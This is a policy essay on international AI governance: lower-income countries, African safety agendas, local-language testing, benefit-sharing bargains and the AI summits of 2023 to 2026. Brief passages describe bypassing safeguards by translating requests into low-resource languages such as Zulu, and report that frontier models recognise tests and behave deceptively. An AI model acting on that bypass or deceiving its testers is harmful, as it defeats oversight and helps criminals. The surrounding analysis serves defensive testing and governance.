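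The claim about open models has grown more important as the models have improved. The UN panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building encourages countries to adapt open-weight models to local needs, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Most people who do this will build something like a better Yoruba speech service. But the same freedom lets someone remove a model's safeguards, and a law that covers only the original developers would not stop a programmer in Lagos from doing so.

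It wouldn't stop one in Lisbon either. This gives every country reason to outlaw dangerous misuse, but it doesn't justify paying special attention to poorer ones. Governments can't watch every computer that runs an open model, so the most effective control is still the developer's decision about whether to publish it. Developers in the United States and China make most of those decisions for the strongest models.

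### Votes and the argument from development

Lower-income countries have more influence where states write rules together. Abungu and colleagues support this claim with two cases in which an argument these countries adopted affected international rules.

Climate negotiators faced the argument that moving to low-carbon energy would hinder economic growth. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits only for industrialised countries. This was fair in that those countries had caused most past emissions, but exempting developing countries weakened the treaty. The US Senate objected to the exemption, the United States never ratified the treaty, and China, which had no binding limit under it, later became the world's largest emitter.

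The other case is about medicines. World Trade Organization rules from 1995 required members to protect drug patents. During the AIDS epidemic, African governments, Brazil, India and others argued that public health mattered more. In 2001 the organisation's members declared that a government could license a company to make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. Poorer states had changed how a major agreement worked, despite resistance from powerful drug companies.

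Abungu and colleagues then ask what would happen if lower-income countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. They mean AI that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands its own strategic position. Judging by the climate case, these countries might demand exemptions from safety rules or host companies that want to avoid those rules.

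One sign of this is the enthusiasm for AI in the September 2026 BRICS declaration. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the UN itself has long presented AI adoption as a prerequisite for development. He fears this will make poorer countries more dependent on a few large companies.

But a country can want AI without wanting the most advanced AI. The UN panel advises that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build small ones for particular tasks, and says the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models remain uncertain. A government that accepts this advice has little reason to oppose a limit that covers only new frontier models, though that might change if one of those models produced a malaria cure.

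The two precedents also differ from AI in ways that weaken the argument. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so no small group could solve the climate problem alone. Brazil and India had factories that could make cheap medicines, which gave them leverage beyond their votes. Very few countries can train a frontier model, so an agreement between the United States and China could greatly reduce the danger without Malawi's support. Wider support would still help persuade the countries that host data centres to enforce the agreement.

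### How weak safety can undo the benefits

People in poorer countries also have their own reasons to want safe AI. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, report that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. No African country had an AI safety institute. They propose five measures:

- policies that put first the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms
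- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

Many of the dangers they describe are already present. During the Tigray war in Ethiopia, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech made ethnic conflict worse. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to write comments about Ghana's presidential election. Rights policies and public education would help with such harms but do little about a system that escaped human control. The institute and the language tests could help with both. Abungu and Adan are also among the 25 or so people who wrote the African agenda, so the two papers' views are not wholly independent.

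An unsafe tool can cancel its own benefits. Suppose a medical chatbot saves 100 lives a year, but a faulty update causes ten deaths a month and nobody notices for six months. Those 60 deaths would exceed the 50 lives the chatbot would normally save in that time. Patients might then avoid the chatbot even after the developer had fixed it.

They might also lose trust in their clinics. Segun and colleagues write that disinformation during the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo led people to refuse treatment and even attack health workers. AI did not cause this, and nobody has measured how often a failed AI tool has a similar effect. Even the Penda trial in Kenya was too small to detect rare injuries. So the case for safety here depends more on a plausible chain of events than on recorded failures.

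Clinics that depend on computers also need help when someone attacks those computers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams, which handle cyberattacks and other computer emergencies, while low-income countries had six. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that he took the figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

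The comparison overstates the difference between individual countries, because there are more than three times as many high-income economies as low-income ones. Even so, high-income countries average about six teams each, while the 25 low-income countries have six in total. Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* supports the low number, reporting the experts' estimate that only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team, which would be five of the 25.

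The number of teams does not show how good they are, and much of their work has nothing to do with AI. But a hospital under attack needs the same help whether or not the attacker used AI. Governments can also set up new teams fairly quickly with outside support. The World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) lists new national teams in Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic.

### Tests in local languages

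People can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the UN panel's November brief. The panel suggests that countries develop test questions with native speakers to check how models perform in their languages.

The two aims support each other most clearly in making models safe in languages such as Zulu. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Zulu, perhaps because its developer trained it to refuse mostly with English examples. A criminal anywhere in the world could then translate the request into Zulu and translate the answer back. The model could also fail Zulu speakers themselves, for example by missing the warning signs in a suicidal teenager's message. Tests by native speakers could expose both failures, and the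 developer could then correct them for everyone.

How much this reduces extreme risk is uncertain. If a model works poorly in a language, its instructions for making a weapon may be too garbled to be much use to a terrorist. The danger is probably greatest in languages in which a model works well but its safeguards are weak.

The panel also found that data and the rules for managing it can be reused more widely than other investments but receive the least money, Xinhua reports. For example, recordings and checked translations that a clinic collects to improve a medical service could later help a school or a team of safety testers.

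### A health ministry buys a foreign model

Suppose a health ministry in the Horn of Africa buys an American model to advise nurses who speak Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in Tigrinya (Phillips, 2026, *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*). The ministry therefore has to check the model before nurses rely on it, monitor it afterwards, and be able to stop using it.

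| What the ministry must be able to do | How it could do this | Use against extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test medical accuracy | Nurses check the model's advice on local cases | Little |
| Test safeguards | Tigrinya speakers make dangerous requests and see whether the model refuses | High, if the developer fixes the failures |
| Test updates | Staff repeat the same questions before clinics receive a new version | Some, because an unexpected change may be a warning |
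| Monitor patients | Clinics record errors and compare patients' health with and without the tool | Little |
| Monitor the system | Engineers record requests and the other computers that the model contacts | Some, because the records may reveal an attack or an AI agent exceeding its task |
| Report incidents | Officials tell the developer and other governments about serious failures | High, if the same failure could happen elsewhere |
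| Switch the system off | Engineers cut its access to records and clinics use a backup | Some, because this limits local damage |

The safeguard test can be inexpensive. The ministry might ask native speakers to write 200 requests that a safe model should refuse, such as how to contaminate a water supply. If the model refused 196 of them in English but only 150 in Tigrinya, the developer would have 46 more failures to correct in Tigrinya than in English. Native speakers should write the requests because a bad machine translation could confuse the model and make it look safe.

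Monitoring is harder if nurses use other AI tools without telling the ministry. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, describes growing risks from such "shadow AI" as officials gain access to tools faster than governments issue rules for them. A nurse who types a patient's symptoms into a chatbot on her own phone leaves no record for the ministry to check. A ban might only encourage her to hide it, so the ministry would do better to provide a tool she prefers.

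So that the ministry can switch the model off safely, its contract should let it refuse an update and keep copies of its own data. Nurses should practise working without the model for a day, in case they have forgotten how. The World Bank advises governments to make their systems work with several AI providers, which would also let the ministry change suppliers if a foreign company or government cut off its service.

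None of this would show the ministry whether the model could help an expert design a new pathogen. Testing for that requires specialists in biological weapons and usually a version of the model without its normal safeguards. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reports the UN panel's July finding that governments mostly receive only the test results developers choose to share. The panel also found that frontier models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave deceptively. A model could therefore pass the ministry's tests and still behave dangerously elsewhere.

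The ministry could switch the model off in its clinics, but only the developer and the American government could stop it from running in an American data centre, protect its weights from theft, or delay the developer's next system.

### Whether poor countries should spend experts on extreme risk

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that a poor country should leave extreme risk to others. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States and China accounted for about 88% of the total, and private organisations worldwide produced 91%. Five specialists in Malawi are unlikely to change what these companies build. They might do much more good by improving a crop-disease service or organising a hospital's records.

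Gill's partial answer, from an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, is that AI's risks do not arise only at the frontier, because people can suffer wherever someone deploys a system without adequate safeguards. This is a good reason for Malawi to test the AI its hospitals use. But most of those risks are not extreme, so his answer does not address the sceptic's point about preventing catastrophe.

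The sceptic is largely right about work that requires rare skills and expensive computers. If Britain shares its results, a poor country gains little by repeating a British test of whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon. The same goes for research on how to control future systems, unless a local scientist has an unusually good idea and funding from elsewhere.

The objection is much weaker for work that the country needs anyway. If the health ministry already has a team checking 1,000 medical answers in Tigrinya, having it also check answers to 200 dangerous requests costs perhaps a fifth more. Testers in London can't check these answers without Tigrinya speakers. An incident response team that already protects hospitals and banks would also help defend them against attacks by an AI system. Supporting a sensible safety treaty may take a diplomat a few days.

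The objection also doesn't apply equally to every lower-income country. India has many AI engineers and large data centres, so its inspectors could significantly affect whether companies obeyed a limit on AI training. A country with one overworked specialist and no large data centre should probably have that person help hospitals choose safe AI tools.

Countries can also share this work through an African institute like the one Segun and colleagues propose. If 30 of the African Union's 55 members each lent it one specialist, the institute could test models in dozens of languages without any government giving up a whole team. It could send its findings to developers and to hospitals in every member country. But it could not force developers to hand over models before release or to fix the faults it found. For that, African governments would need either bargaining power, such as control over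 access to their markets, or help from the developers' home governments.

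## Offering benefits in return for safety commitments

Most African governments have little bargaining power over AI developers, but richer states want things from these governments, such as votes for safety rules and help enforcing limits on chips and training. Poorer countries could therefore accept safety rules in return for technology or money.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sets out what richer states and companies could offer and why they might want to. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published it.

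### Why anyone would share

Dennis and colleagues find three motives for benefit sharing:

- economic growth and development, because markets alone may bring AI's gains to poorer countries slowly, while automation erodes the advantage that low wages give them
- technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests
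- geopolitical aims, such as winning allies and customers, or persuading other countries to accept safety standards

The motives can conflict within one programme. Suppose the American government pays for Kenyan hospitals to use an American model. Patients may benefit and an American company gains customers, but Kenya comes to depend on a service it doesn't control. Dennis and colleagues note that a donor with geopolitical aims may see this dependence as an advantage.

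### Resources, access or money

A donor could share the resources for building AI, mainly computing power, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods. States could set up a common pool of computing power, much as European countries jointly fund the physics laboratory CERN. Governments, charities or cloud companies could also subsidise time on existing machines. Local firms could then build and sell their own products, so this route does the most for self-determination and could create new industries.

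But one resource is of little use without the others. A country that receives chips also needs people who can program them, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India still worked there. Sharing resources also carries the greatest risk to safety. Someone could use the shared compute to train a dangerous model, or a new competitor could push existing developers to cut back on testing.

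Sharing access means letting people use finished AI systems through an app, a paid API or open weights. This can help growth sooner because the recipient doesn't have to pay for research. It does less for self-determination, since the provider of a hosted system can withdraw it. Wider access also gives criminals more opportunities.

Governments could subsidise access to AI, or developers could charge less in poorer countries. In January 2025 a year of ChatGPT Plus cost $240 everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Netflix already varies its prices by country. An AI company that did the same would have to stop customers in rich countries from disguising their location to get the lower price. Government support has been small so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million to help other countries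 buy American AI technology.

The remaining option is to share the financial proceeds of AI. Governments could tax AI companies and spend more on aid, or an international fund could buy shares in the companies and pay out the dividends. Recipients could spend the money on vaccines or roads if they needed those more than AI, which makes money the most flexible benefit. It also carries the least danger of misuse, but it does not by itself give a country any say over AI. The main risks are that donors never pay or that officials in the receiving country divert the money.

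Companies could also commit themselves in advance through a "windfall clause", which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019. A company that signs one promises to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. For example, a company that promised half of any annual profit above $1 trillion would owe $100 billion if it made $1.2 trillion in a year.

A company gives up little by agreeing to a windfall clause early, when windfall profits seem unlikely, and the promise improves its public image. Shareholders would have strong reason to resist paying once the profits arrived, so Dennis and colleagues think the commitment should be legally binding from the start. OpenAI began with a similar arrangement, under which returns to investors above a cap would go to a non-profit organisation. By January 2025, news reports said it planned to abandon the cap. A windfall clause is also a poor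 way to pay for safety commitments that governments need now, because the money may not come for decades, if at all.

### What the nuclear bargain delivered

The best-known deal offering technology in return for restraint concerns nuclear energy. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

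Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine have nuclear weapons today. It is hard to say how much of this is due to Article IV, because many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme has brought real but mostly modest benefits. It helps hospitals set up radiotherapy and scientists breed better crops. In the 1990s it helped rid Zanzibar's main island of the tsetse fly, which spreads a disease that kills cattle, by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

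Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting nuclear electricity, the benefit that had seemed most important in the 1950s. Few poor countries got it, because power stations cost too much and many national grids were too small. Africa's only working nuclear power station is in South Africa, and it opened in 1984, when the country was outside the treaty and secretly building nuclear weapons.

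The restraint also failed in some cases. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq signed, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found that it had been running a secret weapons programme. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2008 the main supplier countries opened civilian nuclear trade to India without requiring it to join the treaty, which made membership look less valuable to countries that had accepted the treaty's limits. Dennis and colleagues add that the lasting inequality between countries with and without nuclear weapons has caused growing resentment.

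Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers watch has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors can also count chips, as they can fuel rods, but not copies of a model, so the nuclear comparison is much better for chips than for trained models.

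### Versions for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would obtain advanced systems and distribute them to countries that markets serve badly. It could resemble Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines in bulk for poorer countries. The Collaborative might pay a developer to adapt a model to neglected languages, negotiate a low price and help governments train staff. More speculatively, it could admit only countries that agreed to regulate AI strictly or limit its military use.

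Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, acknowledge that the most useful general systems may also be the most dangerous to spread. They also question whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development projects would, since many people there lack much more than access to a model.

Belfield would use access to advanced chips as the reward. An international AI agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without its approval could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share benefits, as the IAEA does. The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with far fewer chips.

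*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to enforce international AI standards. An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies, as meeting the standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. One reckless developer could therefore cause a country's other exporters to lose access to certified markets, which would give the country's government a strong reason to supervise that developer.

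GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* models its plan on the international bodies for aviation and shipping. A country can close its airspace to planes from an uncertified jurisdiction. Customs officers would have a harder job with AI, because they can't tell from a car part whether an engineer used an uncertified system to design it.

Certification could also be expensive for a poor country that has never trained a large model. Zeng and colleagues argue that when developed countries set the standards, latecomers face higher costs to comply and take part. They also cite an index for 2025 in which only 6 of 40 countries had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. A simpler certificate would reduce the burden. For example, a country with no large data centre might only have to report any plans to build one.

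*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and puts forward a "conditional AI safety treaty", whose condition applies to models rather than to benefits. Above a certain amount of training compute, developers would have to pass audits by AI safety institutes, and governments would have to pause any model the institutes judged too dangerous. The lowest thresholds in the reviewed proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold.

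Scholefield and colleagues treat shared technology as an extra incentive for countries that are not at the frontier, alongside joint research and trade rules. They also cite a study finding that international treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included means of enforcement. This finding favours Trager and colleagues' approach. But Scholefield and colleagues think their own treaty could be effective only if the United States and China joined, and both countries need other countries' technology less than Malawi does.

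### When a state would join

A simple condition captures the reasoning behind these offers. A state has reason to join if

access gained − cost of restraint + added safety > value of staying outside.

The cost of restraint includes inspectors' salaries, lost data-centre business and some loss of independence. Added safety includes only what the state's own membership contributes, because the state benefits from the safety other countries have already created whether or not it joins.

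Suppose a country that accepts an offer gets AI access worth 10 units, gives up 4 through restraint, and gains 1 from the added safety its membership brings. Joining is then worth 7. The country should accept if it could get only 5 without joining, but not if a strong open-weight model appears and raises that to 8. Open models usually follow closed ones within months, so an offer of model access alone may soon lose its appeal.

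| Situation | Access | Cost | Added safety | Value of joining | Value outside | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| A strong open model appears | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | No |
| Donors then add compute and training | 12 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Donors instead pay half the cost of restraint | 10 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Original offer, but the state expects only a 60% chance of delivery | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No |

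The table suggests offering things that people can't download, such as compute, salaries for inspectors or help after a cyberattack. It also shows how much trust matters, because with an outside value of 5, the country should refuse the original offer unless it thinks the chance of delivery is above 80%.

Making benefits conditional on safety commitments makes it hard for one exchange to serve both aims. Malawi has no frontier developers to restrain, so it gives up little by joining, but its membership adds little safety. India, Brazil and the Gulf states could host large training runs, so their commitments are worth much more to other countries, and they can demand more in return. A donor who wanted to buy as much safety as possible would therefore spend most of the money in middle-income and rich countries. The poorest countries would need a separate programme, or a rule that reserves part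 of the benefits for them.

A state must also have a reason to stay in an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two rivals that have agreed to limit AI development, either of which could break the agreement and restart the race. The agreement is more stable if breaking it first gives a state only a small advantage, and if keeping it greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Sharing technology could make the agreement less stable. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing might bring a lagging country close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile.

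### Leverage over poor states

A powerful state can satisfy the participation condition with a threat as well as a reward. Suppose a country gets 5 units outside an agreement. A coalition then restricts the country's trade, which cuts its benefit to 2, and offers access worth 7 if it joins. With the same cost and added safety as before, joining is worth 4. The country should accept because 4 is more than 2, even though it had 5 before the coalition restricted its trade. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which leading states introduce new controls on technology and then offer to relax them in return for concessions.

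An agreement can also start fairly and become coercive later. Once hospitals and tax offices depend on a foreign model, its home government can threaten to cut them off over an unrelated dispute. Conditions on use can also do lasting harm. Under the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for clean energy projects in developing countries, many technology transfers came with patent terms that made the technology hard for recipients to adapt.

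In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect benefit sharing to strengthen the United States and China unless other countries organise. They point to two precedents where sharing fell short. Countries that give foreign scientists access to genetic resources usually fail to get a fair share of the resulting medicines, and most countries have been left behind in space exploration despite the UN's call for it to benefit everyone. They compare AI benefit sharing to foreign aid, since great powers can use both to compete with each other.

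A supporter of conditions can reply that poor countries are already dependent, and that a written agreement could protect them better than an ordinary subscription does. The agreement could require donors to give a year's notice before withdrawing access and forbid them to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. A partial model is the reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019. A member that meets its safeguards obligations can buy fuel from the reserve if its normal supply fails. A neutral body could similarly hold copies of models and enough compute to run them.

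These protections depend on the recipients' power to insist on them. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India may have that power, because it is the largest open market for technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. Malawi has no comparable advantage, so it would probably have to bargain as part of a group.

### Spreading dangerous abilities

India's 1974 nuclear test showed that shared technology can be used for the purpose the bargain was meant to prevent. With AI, criminals as well as governments could misuse what is shared. The usual response is to share in ways the provider can supervise, such as hosted access.

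Supervision makes sharing safer, but it also gives the provider power to withdraw the benefit. The table compares some options.

| What a donor shares | Danger if someone misuses it | Can the donor take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a frontier model | Moderate, because the developer can filter requests | Yes, immediately |
| Cloud computing time | Moderate, because the provider can look for large training runs | Yes, immediately |
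| Advanced chips | High in large numbers | Only with difficulty |
| Weights of a frontier model | High | No |
| A narrow tool, such as a crop-disease model | Low | No, if users have their own copy |
| Money, power lines or internet cables | Low | No, once delivered |

The options in the last two rows avoid the worst of both problems. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and AI applications for particular development goals, since these carry little risk and governments can pursue them before settling every other question. A narrow crop-disease tool can't help anyone build a weapon, and an internet cable is useful even if AI brings fewer benefits than hoped.

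However, if the donor can't take a benefit back, the recipient could break its commitments and still keep the benefit. Once the cable is in place, for example, the recipient could stop letting inspectors into its data centres.

### Promises that donors do not keep

Recipients have at least as much reason to worry about broken promises. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of the 31 donor countries the OECD tracked gave more than that. No court can make a government pay what it has pledged. A company's promise may be no more reliable, as OpenAI's plan to drop its profit cap suggests. A recipient government could reasonably refuse to give up anything permanent in return for a pledge.

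Both sides can reduce the danger that the other breaks the deal by acting in stages. Suppose donors promise a country five regional computing centres, one a year, and the country agrees to regular inspections of its large data centres. The inspections stop if the donors stop paying, and the donors build no more centres if the inspectors can't get in. Neither side can lose much more than a year's contribution. This works less well when one side has to do something it can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. The other side could then put money in escrow first.

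Delivering benefits in stages also makes failure visible early. A government that receives nothing in the first year can say so publicly and leave the agreement, whereas under a pledge to "support capacity-building by 2035" it would have nothing to check for almost a decade.

### Payment or right

A more basic objection is that rich countries should not attach conditions to what people already have a right to. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone has the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. If people also have a moral claim to benefit from AI, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, a sick child does not lose that claim because her government refuses to sign a safety treaty. Making her treatment depend on the signature would punish her for a decision she had no part in.

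This objection is strong mainly when the conditions apply to basic services. Nobody has an obvious right to 10,000 advanced chips without inspections, for example. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy but ties it to the promise not to build weapons. Donors could therefore provide medical tools, connectivity and training to everyone, and reserve large amounts of compute or early access to frontier models for countries that accept safety rules.

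Donors can give unconditional help without weakening the incentive to join. In the original example, joining was worth 7 and staying outside was worth 5. If donors give every country an extra 3 units whether or not it joins, the values become 10 and 8, and the country still gains 2 by joining. But if donors take those 3 units out of the 10 they had offered to members, joining is still worth 7 while staying outside is worth 8, and the country stays out. To respect the right and keep the incentive, donors must therefore provide more than they would under a purely conditional offer.

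### The Oxford proposals of December 2025

Some benefits can have safety measures built in without being traded for safety commitments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) made four proposals of this kind to the organisers of the New Delhi summit. The proposals came from a workshop of experts from richer and poorer countries.

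The largest proposal is for public AI infrastructure, modelled on India's digital payment system. Countries would share efficient basic models, datasets in many languages and standard connections between systems, and each country could adapt these for its own clinics and schools. The first hub could run on India's national supercomputers, give developers free computing time and train officials from partner countries. The summit's declaration would commit signatories to open-weight models, representative datasets and responsible licences.

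This would do a lot for self-determination, since no foreign company could withdraw the models. It could also make conditional offers less attractive by raising the value of staying outside. That drawback is acceptable for small, efficient models, because they add little to extreme risk. Applying the same commitment to frontier systems would be much more dangerous, so signatories would need to specify in the declaration which models it covered.

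A post-deployment review, led by experts from Global Majority countries, would collect evidence of how AI helps and harms people there once it is in use. It would cover problems such as disinformation, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work. Few trials have measured AI's effects on patients or pupils, so this may be the most useful of the four for its cost. It would reveal less about extreme risk unless the reviewers also recorded near misses, such as an AI agent accessing computers without permission.

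The licensing proposal borrows from global health, where companies have put patents into common pools and charged poorer countries less for medicines. AI companies could do the same with important techniques, while governments could relax copyright for research and protect traditional knowledge. Licences would help a university in Accra with the staff and computers to use a patented method, but they would do little for a clinic without electricity. They also would not force a developer to release a model it prefers to keep secret.

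The last proposal is to form coalitions around shared needs rather than the division between North and South. Some countries might buy cloud computing together, while others train specialists or run joint tests of AI safety. Coalitions could also give small countries some of the bargaining power they lack. A developer might refuse to let one health ministry test a medical model before release, but it would lose more sales by refusing twenty ministries that planned to buy the model together.

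## How four AI summits balanced the two aims, 2023 to 2026

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. They could have used any of them to agree bargains of this kind, but no country accepted safety rules in return for chips, models or money. The summits did produce four declarations, two sets of company promises, several new public bodies and announcements of very large investments. The summits differed greatly in who had a say, what the signatories promised, what money or institutions backed the promises, who would check that they were kept, and whether anything tied safety to benefits.

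### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the first summit to decide on next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration, as did the European Union. The twenty-eight also included Rwanda, which the World Bank classes as low-income, and India, Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, which it then classed as lower-middle-income.

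In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signatories warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They thought the harm could come from misuse or from systems that do not follow human intentions, and they were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that developers of unusually powerful models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

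The declaration's signatories resolved to cooperate more closely on frontier risk, to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, and to write national policies that included tools for safety testing. They were much vaguer about development. They welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, without saying who should adopt these policies or how much help to give. The declaration sets aside no money for either aim and names nobody to check progress.

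On the second day, a smaller group discussed safety testing. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group was made up of ten rich countries, the EU, and companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had signed the declaration but were not in this group, and neither was China. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that governments and companies at the summit agreed to state-led tests of new models before release. The work on testing led Britain, the United States, Singapore and the EU to set up AI safety institutes, but no comparable body followed for development.

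The declaration connects the two aims in a single sentence, where the signatories promised to continue safety research so that everyone could enjoy AI's benefits. Safety research can help with this, for example by testing AI in Tigrinya or Zulu, but the signatories did not promise to run such tests.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together. In the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". Inclusivity ranked much higher than it had at Bletchley Park, but no lower-income country signed. The signatories were the same ten countries, plus the EU, that had discussed safety testing with AI companies six months earlier.

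The leaders promised to support safety institutes and encourage networks between them. On inclusivity, they called for cooperation to bridge AI and digital divides, and said they would include a wide range of people in governance discussions. The declaration created no new body or budget for this.

Ministers from a larger group of countries, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, issued a separate statement the next day. They went further than the leaders on extreme risk by discussing models that could help someone make biological weapons or could evade human oversight. China signed neither text.

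The most concrete promises came from the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to decide, before a dangerous ability appeared, what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, then to test its models against that threshold and explain how it would keep them below it. If it could not keep a model below the threshold, it would not develop or release that model. For example, a company might decide that no model should give a chemistry student substantial help making a nerve agent. If tests showed that a new model did this and its safeguards were easy to remove, the company would have to hold the model back.

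Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, so outsiders had little power to verify compliance. Still, the commitments specified what companies should do and when, and most of the sixteen have since published a safety framework. On benefits, the companies promised only in general terms to apply AI to the world's greatest challenges, and did not mention prices in poorer countries or performance in neglected languages.

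### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the third summit, with India as co-host. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories included China, India and seven African countries, among them Nigeria and South Africa.

This time the signatories put development first, citing an urgent need to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build AI capacity. They also wanted to make AI open and avoid concentrated markets. On safety, they praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' commitments, but they themselves promised only to keep addressing threats to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention frontier AI, weapons or loss of control.

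The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for almost opposite reasons. According to Singh and colleagues, the British government said the statement was unclear about global governance and did not do enough about AI's effect on national security. Vice President JD Vance gave the American objection in a speech, saying that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation and that governments should talk more about AI's opportunities. Adding more about national security might have persuaded Britain to sign, but it would not have addressed the American objection.

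The Paris summit did more than its predecessors to fund the second aim. Its statement announced a platform for "public interest AI" to support shared data, models, computing power and training. According to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, the platform's main funder is Current AI, a partnership founded by Martin Tisné, who was also France's envoy for public interest AI at the summit. Current AI began with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

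At the same summit, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment in Europe, about 500 times what Current AI had at its launch. The two amounts are not strictly comparable, because the European plan includes private investment that may never arrive, but the difference gives some idea of how little money there was for shared benefit.

The signatories also reaffirmed that they would start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, both of which now exist. The statement does not make access to the public interest platform conditional on safety measures.

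### Who endorsed the New Delhi declaration

The fourth summit, in February 2026, was the first in a developing country and by far the largest. Singh and colleagues report about 600,000 visitors, delegations from more than 100 countries, and 22 heads of state or government. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* reports that neither the United States nor China sent its head of state, and that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year.

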